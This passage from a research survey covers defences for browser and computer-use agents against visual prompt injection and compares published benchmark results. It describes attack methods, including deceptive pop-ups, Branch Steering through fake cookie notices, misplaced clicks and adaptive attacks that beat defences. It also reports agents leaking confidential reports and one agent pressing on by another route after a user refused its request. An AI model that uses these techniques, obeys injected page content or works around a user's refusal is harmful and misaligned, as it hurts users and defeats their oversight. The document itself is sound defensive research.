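The easiest defence is for the developer to add a warning to the agent's instructions, such as to ignore pop-ups or reject anything that conflicts with the user's request. In *MMA-SafetyBench*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that an instruction to put safety first made fake system alerts and similar attacks succeed less often but did not stop them entirely.

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* found no benefit from three warnings taken from earlier studies. Without a defence, pop-ups compromised a browser agent in 89.3% of runs and a computer-use agent in 92.0%. With the warnings, the rates were 89.4% to 93.7% for the browser agent and 96.5% to 98.7% for the computer-use agent. A warning about suspicious instructions doesn't help much if nothing on the screen looks suspicious. These pop-ups asked the agent to do ordinary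 things, such as signing in again or confirming that it was human, and their harmful destinations appeared only in the page's code.

Worked examples protected the computer-use agent better than warnings did, but not the browser agent. Four examples of an agent reasoning about an attack and avoiding it cut the attack success rate to 36.9% for the computer-use agent, but left it at 90.9% for the browser agent. Both agents ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, and a more capable model might make better use of the same advice.

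### Hardening the visual encoder

The visual encoder is the part of the model that turns an image into numbers the rest of the model can use. The computed images described earlier exploit it, because small changes to the pixels can cause large changes in those numbers. Hardening retrains the encoder to prevent this. If φ is the original encoder and φ′ the hardened one, a common method is to

minimise the average over images x of max ‖φ′(x + δ) − φ(x)‖², subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

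The hardened encoder should therefore represent an altered photograph of a cartridge in almost the same way as the original encoder represented the unaltered one. Hardening often makes the encoder somewhat worse at reading ordinary images, which is a problem for an agent that depends on small labels and buttons.

Hardening can't help against a fake dialog, because the encoder already reads the dialog correctly. *The Perception Gap*, a survey that compares nine published defences for vision models against seven kinds of attack, concludes that none fully protects computer-use agents from deceptive text or interfaces. It also finds that the defences are much less effective when the model works as an agent, because researchers designed them for different images and attackers.

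### Probes and classifiers

An injection probe inspects incoming content before the model acts on it. Anthropic describes its probes as lightweight detectors trained on the model's internal representations, the numbers the model computes as it reads. *WARD* (2026) instead uses a separate guard model that runs in parallel with the agent and receives the user's task, the screenshot and the page's code.

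A guard model can be attacked too, for example with text saying that the page is harmless. *WARD* therefore trains its guard on examples of such attacks and against an attacker that keeps improving.

When a detector raises an alarm, the harness can stop the run or just warn the model. Anthropic described the warning approach in February 2026, but a warned model can still make the wrong choice. Anthropic's strongest protection, auto mode, adds an action classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions after the model has chosen them.

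Protection depends heavily on the quality of the safeguards. When an attacker had 100 attempts per environment, the original safeguards in Anthropic's browser extension lowered the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%. Improved classifiers and a better response to what they flagged lowered it to 1.4%.

### Results with and without safeguards

Anthropic's system cards report test attacks on the same model with and without safeguards. The table gives results from the cards for Opus 4.6 (February), Opus 4.8 (May) and Opus 5 (July), all with extended reasoning. Attackers had 200 attempts per scenario in the GUI tests and ten in the browser tests.

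| Model and setting | Successful attempts, without safeguards (%) | With safeguards (%) | Scenarios with a success, without safeguards (%) | With safeguards (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, GUI | 17.8 | 9.7 | 78.6 | 57.1 |
| Opus 4.8, GUI | 7.1 | 5.1 | 50.0 | 57.1 |
| Opus 4.8, browser | 31.5 | 0.5 | 62.8 | 3.9 |
| Opus 5, browser | 3.7 | 0.0 | 8.5 | 0.0 |

The safeguards stopped more than 98% of the successful browser attacks on Opus 4.8 but less than a third of the successful GUI attacks. The rise from 50.0% to 57.1% in the share of scenarios with at least one successful attack is due to chance. It comes from one of the 14 scenarios, in which the attacker failed 200 times without safeguards and succeeded once with them.

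The September card for Fable 5.1 shows a similar contrast. Each cell gives the result without safeguards, then with them. The safeguards were injection probes in the GUI test and auto mode in the browser test.

| Model | GUI: successful attempts (%) | GUI: scenarios with a success, of 14 | Browser: successful attempts (%) | Browser: environments with a success, of 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.07 / 0.07 | 2 / 2 | 2.64 / 0 | 10 / 0 |
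| Claude Opus 5 | 0.18 / 0.18 | 1 / 1 | 2.09 / 0 | 7 / 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.25 / 1.46 | 4 / 4 | 0.28 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.50 / 1.93 | 6 / 5 | 6.04 / 0.09 | 18 / 1 |

Too few GUI attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 to show whether the probes helped. For the other two models, the probes stopped roughly a quarter to a third of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

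Anthropic doesn't explain why safeguards work so much better in browsers. The action classifier in auto mode may contribute, but the success rate of browser attacks on Opus 4.8 had already fallen to 0.5% in May, in a test whose description doesn't mention a classifier. The probes might also detect text in a page's code more easily than text in a screenshot. The most likely reason may be that the attacks differed, since the GUI tests used an attacker trained on the test scenarios, while the browser tests reused a fixed set of attacks.

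### What a zero means when the attacks are old

In the July results, Opus 5 with auto mode resisted all ten attempts in each of 129 environments. The Decoder reported this under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. By the calculation used for Saban's audit, the result is still compatible with attacks of this kind succeeding in up to 2.8% of environments.

A bigger limitation is that red-teamers built the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7. The July card calls the test adaptive, but its unprotected results for Opus 4.8 match those in the May card, which says that its attacks were replayed and may miss weaknesses specific to other models. The zeros for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 therefore show that the protected models resist attacks that worked on an older one, but not how well they would resist an attacker who rewrites failed attempts.

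In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that an attacker who adapts to a defence usually wins. They tested 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get past a model's rules), including some with reported attack success rates near zero. They adapted their attacks to each defence, using gradients, reinforcement learning, random search and human ingenuity, and got past all 12. The original tests had mostly used attacks designed without knowledge of the defence.

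These defences were designed for text. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* tested whether the same objection applies to defences for agents that read screens. The attacker knew how each defence worked, but not its weights, and could revise a pop-up for up to ten rounds. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the attack achieved its goal, first with fixed pop-ups and then with revised ones.

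| Defence | Browser agent | Computer-use agent |
|---|---|---|
| WARD, larger version (guard model) | 87.0 / 92.0 | 91.5 / 96.1 |
| SnapGuard (screenshot detector) | 15.9 / 80.6 | 24.3 / 78.3 |
| DeAction (checks each action against the task) | 70.4 / 74.1 | 60.9 / 88.3 |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 90.9 / 95.2 | 36.9 / 69.8 |

SnapGuard looked like the best defence only when the attacker could not respond to it. Nearly all its alarms came from a check on the page's visual complexity, and the test pages happened to have plain borders. It was therefore mostly detecting the pages' appearance, which the attacker could change.

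Anthropic's coding tests support the same conclusion. With probes on, the earlier version of the Shade attacker succeeded in 0.39% of attempts against Opus 5. The longer-trained version succeeded in 18.21%, and at least once in each of the 40 scenarios. Against Fable 5.1, the rate with probes rose from 2.05% to 12.80%. Anthropic warns in the card that fixed sets of attacks can give false reassurance, citing Nasr and colleagues.

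### Does it help to make attacks more expensive?

The usual reply is that a defence can be worth having even if a determined attacker eventually gets past it. OpenAI says it aims to make attacks on Atlas increasingly difficult and costly, a more modest goal than preventing them. The coding results support this reply. Probes raised the number of attempts the longer-trained attacker needed per success from about 1.1 to 5.5 against Opus 5, and from 1.8 to 7.8 against Fable 5.1. Each extra attempt costs the attacker money and gives the defender another chance to notice the attack.

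Several layers can multiply this effect. If an attack fools the model with probability p, and the probe and the action classifier miss it with probabilities m₁ and m₂, the chance that it gets through is

p · m₁ · m₂,

provided the three fail independently. With invented values of 4%, 20% and 10%, that is 0.08%. Anthropic argues that its two layers do fail independently, because one checks incoming content and the other checks outgoing actions. But some attacks are hard for both to detect. A near-target injection that changes a payment from 50 to 51 looks like ordinary content and leads to an ordinary action, so both layers may miss it nearly every time.

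The extra work also matters less if the attacker has to do it only once. In the pop-up benchmark, the attacker refined its pages against one small model, then used them unchanged on agents running two other models with the same defences. The attacks still succeeded in 84% to 95% of runs, on average. OpenAI's cycle of finding attacks and retraining can shorten the time a successful attack keeps working.

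### False alarms and lost work

A detector can stop every attack by flagging every page, so its success rate means little without its false-alarm rate. Because attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than caught attacks. Suppose one page in 10,000 contains an injection, and a probe catches 90% of injections while flagging 1% of harmless pages. In a million pages, it would catch 90 attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms, or 111 for each attack caught. If the alarms are independent, a 20-step task has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm.

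Some published detectors do much worse. DeAction raised an alarm in 43 of 60 runs when the browser agent visited harmless pages, half of which contained only ordinary elements, such as a cookie banner. It also let through about 70% of the fixed attacks. For the computer-use agent, it raised only 5 false alarms in 60 runs.

The same study retrained WARD on the benchmark's own attack pages. The retrained guard stopped all the fixed attacks, but also flagged 76.7% of harmless pop-ups shown to the browser agent and 38.9% of those shown to the computer-use agent, compared with 1.1% before. It seems to have learned to flag pop-ups in general. An agent that stopped at most pop-ups would struggle on much of the web, where people have to deal with them to read a page.

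Anthropic has accepted slightly weaker protection in return for fewer false alarms. In its coding tests, 2.09% of attacks on Opus 4.8 with safeguards succeeded, compared with 0.43% for Opus 4.7, but Anthropic judged the newer model a better compromise between resistance and false alarms. The safeguards introduced with Opus 4.6 had a false-alarm rate 15 times lower in real use than the previous ones. In the browser test, attacks succeeded in three of 389 environments, up from one, a difference small enough to be chance.

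## Can the surrounding system hold when the model is fooled?

Training and screening make it less likely that an attack will deceive the model. Another approach is to assume that some attacks will deceive it anyway, and to limit what a deceived model can do. An agent without access to email can't forward the user's messages, however persuasive a review is, because ordinary software enforces the limit.

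The most ambitious designs use separate models to read untrusted content and to choose actions. In the dual-LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, the planner that controls the agent's tools never reads untrusted content. A second model without tool access reads it instead. CaMeL, a 2025 system by Edoardo Debenedetti and others, applied this idea to agents that call functions. In such agents, the planner can work without seeing the data because a function such as "send email" always does the same thing.

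The effect of a click depends on what is on the screen. The same coordinates might log the user in, delete a file or open an advertisement. A GUI agent therefore normally has to look at the screen to choose each action, and outsiders have written part of what it sees.

### A planner that never sees the screen

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to GUI agents in a January paper, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. They argue that software is predictable enough for a planner to write every step in advance, including what to do when something unexpected appears. The system works like this:

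1. The planner receives the user's request and a list of available functions, but no screenshot. It writes the whole plan at once, as a program with conditions and loops.
2. An ordinary program, the interpreter, runs the plan line by line.
3. When the plan needs information from the screen, the interpreter asks a separate perception model, which might return a description of the page or the position of a button.
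4. When the plan reaches a condition, such as whether a cookie notice is visible, an isolated model compares the description with the condition. The interpreter then follows the matching branch.
5. The interpreter clicks or types, and checks whether the screen changed.

The planner never receives any of the answers. For the printer cartridge, it might write this plan:

- Open the mailbox, search for the last order confirmation, and store the model number that the perception model reads there.
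- Open the shop. If a cookie notice is visible, find its button and click it.
- Find the search box and type the stored number.
- If a result matches the number, find it and click it. Otherwise scroll down and look again, up to three times, then stop.
- If the page confirms that the cartridge fits, find the basket button and click it. Otherwise stop.
- Go to the checkout. If the office address is selected, find the order button and click it. Otherwise stop.

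Real plans averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches in Foerster and colleagues' tests, compared with 52 lines and about four branches for CaMeL's plans in AgentDojo. Roughly half of the steps were fallbacks that a given run never used. This approach can't handle some tasks. For example, if the user asks the agent to follow the instructions in an email, the planner would have to read the email to know what steps to write.

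### What the design guarantees

Let P(q) be the plan, which depends only on the user's request q, and let v be the list of answers that the perception model gives during the run. The function calls that the agent makes are then

calls = path(P(q), v).

An attacker who controls part of the screen can change v, but not the plan P(q). The planner alone determines which functions can run, in what order and under which conditions, a property Foerster and colleagues call control-flow integrity. If a review contains an instruction to forward the user's emails, the attack fails because no branch of the plan forwards anything. This holds however the instruction is worded, as long as the attacker can't tamper with the planner or the interpreter.

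The guarantee does not cover the answers themselves, which also determine what the agent types and where it clicks. An attacker who sends a fake order confirmation could make the agent search for the wrong cartridge, and the planner would not detect the error.

An agent can also do something the planner never intended by making a planned click in the wrong place. *Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a plan to upvote a particular forum post. The researchers altered the page so that the perception model returned the position of another post's downvote button. The agent clicked that button in 4 of 5 runs, while following the plan's intended branch throughout. The plan limits which functions the agent can call, but a call to "click" can do almost anything, depending on where it lands.

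### Branch Steering

Foerster and colleagues themselves identified an attack that diverts the agent without adding an instruction. In Branch Steering, the attacker makes the perception model return a false answer, so the agent follows a branch that the planner wrote for a different situation.

The main example is a fake cookie notice inside an advertising banner. Many websites show cookie notices, so a good plan includes a branch for closing them. When the interpreter queries the perception model for the position of the notice's button, the model returns a position inside the advertisement, and the click opens the attacker's site. Advertising services often check where a banner leads, but the attacker can get around this by sending the agent to a harmless site with weaker checks and placing a second fake notice there.

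How much harm this does depends on the plan. An attacker can redirect the agent or stall its task with one false answer. Diverting a payment requires a plan that already includes a payment, and at least two false answers that fit together, for example about the recipient field and the confirm button. Stealing data requires a plan that both reads something private and sends something out. The cartridge plan includes a purchase, so it is more exposed than a plan to look up the weather.

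Foerster and colleagues tested two countermeasures, both of which use additional models to check the perception model's answers:

- **DOM Consistency** compares the proposed click with the page's code. It flagged the fake notice in 6 of 10 runs when the banner was a simple image, because the code labels that area as an advertisement. In banners written in HTML5, the attacker controls the code and can remove the label.
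- **Multi-Modal Consensus** adds a second model, usually from another company, that compares the answer with the screenshot. It flagged the HTML5 version in 5 of 10 runs.

The checks also stopped harmless tasks. Over five attempts at each of 17 tasks, DOM Consistency raised a false alarm on four tasks and Multi-Modal Consensus on three, mostly by mistaking real cookie notices for fake ones. In a separate demonstration, a banner with computed pixel changes got past both checks. It made the perception model choose a particular drug on a medical website and give a plausible reason for the choice. This attack required access to the perception model's weights.

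### How much work the planner can still do

Foerster and colleagues report that their system retains up to 57% of the performance of a leading model, but this figure overstates how well the system would work in practice. It covers only tasks that an undefended Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent had already solved, and counts a task as solved if any of five plans worked. With a single plan, the system solved 28.4% of those tasks. A user can't know in advance which plan will work, and trying them in turn is risky because the agent may already have bought something by the time a plan fails.

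They also report a 19% improvement for a small open model, UI-TARS, but this compares the best of three plans with one undefended attempt. With one attempt each, the protected version solved 51 of 339 tasks, down from 60 without the defense, even though it used the much stronger GPT-5 as its planner.

Later studies found larger losses. Choudhary and colleagues ran the system on 400 tasks from WebArena, a set of private copies of real websites. It completed 13.2%, compared with 55.1% for an undefended agent. The researchers were testing a competing design and may have put less effort into tuning the older one, but the size of the gap suggests that planning without seeing the screen is a serious handicap.

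### Hiding the untrusted parts of the screen

A planner can see the screen safely if software first removes the parts that outsiders wrote. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, July 2026) introduced a method that replaces those parts of a web page with labelled boxes. The agent sees that the cartridge has three reviews but not what they say. It can still use the shop's menus and buttons, and choose each step after seeing the result of the last one.

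If the agent needs information from a box, it asks an isolated model a question and specifies whether the answer must be yes or no, a number, a date, or a choice from a list. A yes-or-no answer can't carry an instruction from a review to forward emails. If the agent needs free text, the user has to approve it first.

Masking had little effect on task completion in 100 tasks on ten purpose-built sites, but it multiplied costs by 1.05 to 1.84. On a copy of GitLab, a site for software projects, agents with masking completed most of the tasks they could complete without it, and all of them when they could also request free text. No attack succeeded in a test with strengthened prompt injections.

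A lying reviewer can still cause a false "yes" when the agent asks whether a review says the cartridge fits. Nikolić and colleagues limit this problem by sending each review to the isolated model separately, so that an instruction in one review can't change how the model reads the others. That doesn't help when the agent has to pick one item from several written by outsiders, because the attacker needs a false answer about only one of them.

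### Who decides what counts as untrusted?

Nikolić and colleagues assume that the site's owner is honest and, in their main tests, that the owner labels the untrusted parts. When they labelled three sites by hand, each needed 15 to 30 rules. Many owners won't label their sites, so the researchers also had a language model infer the labels from the page's structure, with all the text removed so that an attacker couldn't influence the model. It missed none of the types of untrusted element on Reddit, about 7% on Booking.com and about 11% on GitLab, and any element it misses goes straight to the agent.

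*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, a paper from October 2026, describes a system that hides the whole page or document by default and reveals only what a rule marks as trusted. A missing rule therefore deprives the agent of information but doesn't expose it to an attack. The user supplies a list of trusted websites and contacts. Even on those sites, anything that someone other than the site's operator can change counts as untrusted, including a seller's product title. A language model writes the rules after seeing the page's structure. A final check against the actual text can remove rules but never add any.

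On hand-labelled web pages, this method revealed none of the untrusted elements that could carry free text. The researchers' version of Nikolić and colleagues' automatic labelling revealed 36.7% or 44.1% of them, depending on the language model. That is far worse than Nikolić and colleagues' own results, but the two papers used different models and pages, and the later paper defined untrusted content more broadly and counted individual elements instead of types. The safer default also hid 56.3% to 76.9% of the trusted elements, compared with about 5% for the earlier method.

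### Checking a value before using it

The system in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* also limits the damage from false answers. The planner can't click or type in hidden areas, and can't use a value from untrusted content in an important action until the system has verified it. To verify a value, a component that hasn't seen it works out what it should be from trusted sources, such as the user's request, a contact list or an approved website, and ordinary code compares the two. An attacker can make this check fail, but can't use the wording of the value to persuade the system to accept it.

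For the cartridge, the system could read a model number from the email, then check the printer maker's website for the cartridge that fits. If the two numbers match, the agent may type that number into the shop's search box.

The researchers compared their system with an undefended agent and the CaMeL adaptation. They adapted 42 tasks from WASP, where the agent can ignore the malicious text, and 65 from RedTeamCUA, where it has to read content containing the injection. They also wrote 78 tasks in which the attacker substitutes a plausible value, such as the address of a malicious copy of a program. The table gives results with GPT-5.6 Luna as the planner. Each cell shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, then the percentage of legitimate tasks completed.

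| Task set | Undefended | CaMeL adaptation | *Towards Safe Autonomy* system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection the agent can ignore | 7.1 / 97.6 | 0.0 / 73.8 | 0.0 / 100.0 |
| Injection within needed content | 38.5 / 98.5 | 0.0 / 27.7 | 0.0 / 81.5 |
| Substituted value | 38.5 / 60.3 | 0.0 / 29.5 | 0.0 / 69.2 |

No attack succeeded against either protected system. By the calculation used for Saban's audit, zero successes in 185 tasks are compatible with a true rate of up to 2.0%. Also, nobody revised the attacks after they failed. The stronger argument for these systems is that their design doesn't depend on recognising an attack, though it still depends on correct decisions about what to trust. For example, the researchers let their system use GitHub to verify program names, although outsiders can upload programs there.

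They could not run Nikolić and colleagues' complete agent in their test environment, so they approximated it by removing the verification and the click restrictions from their own system while keeping the masking. With a different planner, Qwen3.8-27B, attacks on this version succeeded in 1 of the 65 RedTeamCUA tasks and 3 of the 78 tasks with substituted values. Masking therefore seems to provide most of the protection in these tests, and verification stops a few attacks that get past it.

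### When the task depends on untrusted content

Some tasks require the agent to act on information that no trustworthy source can confirm. In one test, the user asked the agent to send $100 to a supermarket, but the supermarket's account number appeared only in an untrusted part of the page. The undefended agent made the payment, while the protected agent couldn't because it had nothing to check the number against. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* also gives the example of a user who wants a laptop that meets some condition, where the seller's description is often the only evidence that it does.

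If a request is too vague to verify, such as "follow the instructions on screen", the system prompts the user for a more specific one, such as "install the package that prints coloured text". This helps only when the user knows something about the task that the screen doesn't show.

Choudhary and colleagues accept more risk here in order to complete more tasks. Their system, Secure-CUA, also hides untrusted content, but the planner writes a small program for each step instead of one plan for the whole task. They divide the observation into a trusted part oᵀ and an untrusted part oᵁ. The action must have the form

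a = f(oᵀ, g(oᵁ)),

where the planner fixes both functions before anything reads oᵁ. The function g says what information to extract, and f says how the agent may use it. For the cartridge, g might read the model number from the email and f might type it into the shop's search box. The email can affect what the agent types but not where it types it. A separate model then locates the search box on a screenshot with the untrusted parts hidden, which prevents the misplaced click that worked against the CaMeL adaptation.

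Secure-CUA completed 53.6% of the 400 WebArena tasks, almost as many as the undefended agent. Results varied widely across settings, with a drop of 13.4 percentage points in one that used Claude Opus 5. The researchers wrote the trust labels by hand and tested no attacks on the finished system. They relied instead on a proof that assumes the labels are correct. Unlike the system in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, Secure-CUA doesn't check whether an extracted value is true, so it could send money to a false account number if the planner's program allowed it to type whatever number the page displayed. The lack of this check probably explains part of the difference in completed tasks between the two systems.

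### Separate accounts, sandboxes and website restrictions

Simpler limits work with existing agents, and the easiest is probably a separate account for the agent. If the office gives the agent its own shop account with a small spending limit, and no access to anyone's mailbox, a hijacked agent can waste some money but can't read the staff's email. The user would then have to supply the cartridge's model number, a small inconvenience. This approach works less well for an assistant whose job is to manage the user's own inbox.

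A sandbox, such as a virtual machine, isolates the agent from the rest of the computer. It can protect the user's files, but it doesn't prevent the agent from misusing accounts that are logged in inside the sandbox. For browser agents, a system called ceLLMate applies rules to the requests that the browser sends to websites, so it can block a payment request whatever the agent clicked. Foerster and colleagues point out that desktop programs have no equivalent layer where software could intercept a click.

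The developer can also restrict which websites the agent uses. Nikolić and colleagues describe Agent Origin Sets, a Google Chrome feature that limits an agent to sites relevant to its task and hides embedded pages that come from unrelated sites. This restores some of the separation between sites that the same-origin policy gives people, and would stop the earlier attack in which a banner collected the user's address. It wouldn't stop an attack that stays on one site, such as a review that tells the agent to post the user's card details in a reply. In the action rebinding tests on phones, restricting the agent to approved apps helped the attacker.

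### Permissions for each button

Narrower permissions can address attacks within one site. *Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that decides separately for each button, link and field whether the user's task requires it. An agent buying a bow tie can use the basket but not the password settings. A language model makes each decision using only the task, the element and the chain of page elements that contains it, so a malicious review elsewhere on the page can't influence the result. In a sample of more than 1,500 popular sites, only 1.2% of untrusted content lay on such a chain. The system handles most of those cases by restricting everything below the first sign of outside content, such as a heading that reads "Reviews".

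Average attack success fell from 85.5% to 0.7% in the main tests. The system works only with text, so it would need an extension for agents that use screenshots. It also can't stop attacks that use permissions the task needs. For example, the agent must be able to press the order button, so a fake review could still lead it to order the wrong cartridge.

### Security gained and tasks lost

The table shows how each design affected the completion of harmless tasks. The rows use different models, tasks and trust labels, so they don't form a ranking.

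| Design | Tasks | Completed without the defence (%) | With it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL adaptation | 36 desktop tasks | 58.3 | 8.3 |
| CaMeL adaptation | 400 WebArena tasks | 55.1 | 13.2 |
| *Towards Safe Autonomy* system | The same 36 desktop tasks | 58.3 | 38.9 |
| *Towards Safe Autonomy* system | 99 tasks from Nikolić and colleagues' sites | 91.9 | 49.5 |
| Secure-CUA | 400 WebArena tasks | 55.1 | 53.6 |
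| Prismata | WebArena tasks | 29.9 | 26.6 |

The *Towards Safe Autonomy* system lost nearly half of the tasks on Nikolić and colleagues' sites, where their own agents lost few or none. It lost them because it hides everything by default and refuses to act on unverified information. It also used 7.5 times as many tokens (the billed units of text and image data) as the undefended agent, or 4.2 times as many after discounts for repeated input.

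Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how easily the model is fooled without the stricter system. The researchers tried ten of their harder attacks on Claude models with Anthropic's standard protections. Opus 5 resisted all ten and completed every task. Sonnet 5 fell for two, both times sending a confidential sales report to someone with an email address similar to a colleague's. For a company using Opus 5, the stricter system would have left many tasks unfinished with no added protection against these ten attacks. But results from ten fixed attacks are weak evidence of how a model would fare against an attacker who practises, and isolation is most valuable when attackers have time to practise and a single success would do great harm.

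### Asking the user

Most products rely on the user to confirm any action their other limits allow. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems, found that commercial agents depend heavily on this approval, and that the only alternative is often an automated reviewer the user has little control over. Requiring confirmation prevents few tasks from being completed, as long as the user is available and pays attention.

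People who receive too many approval requests tend to stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command without making its effects clear. These reports show how approval fails but not how often, because people don't usually report confirmations that work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of people who work in software, adds that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than trust.

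*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that an agent asking for approval 500 times a day can be less safe than one asking five times, because a tired reviewer approves the harmful request along with the others. This result comes from a model of human behaviour, not an experiment with people. None of this evidence measures approval fatigue in people supervising GUI agents, but the problem could well be worse there, since users can learn even less from "click at 412, 230" than from a typed command.

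A sandbox can reduce approval requests by letting the agent act freely inside it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that sandboxing cut these requests by 84% in its coding agent. Asking users to approve a whole plan instead lets them judge the task as a unit, but they may grant a broad permission because the plan looks reasonable, as in Zenity's attack that shared the user's Google Drive files.

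Even an attentive user may not have enough information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the facts needed to judge an action may lie outside it, and cites research showing that people rarely notice when a compromised agent deceives them. For the cartridge, one approval request at checkout that shows the item, seller, price and address would probably protect the user better than twenty about individual clicks. Software should take these details from the order page, because a deceived agent might describe the order wrongly. The user would still not learn that the review about compatibility was false.

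Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent continued with a different approach. The software therefore has to block the outcome the user rejected, such as any payment to a particular seller, and not just the one click the agent asked about.
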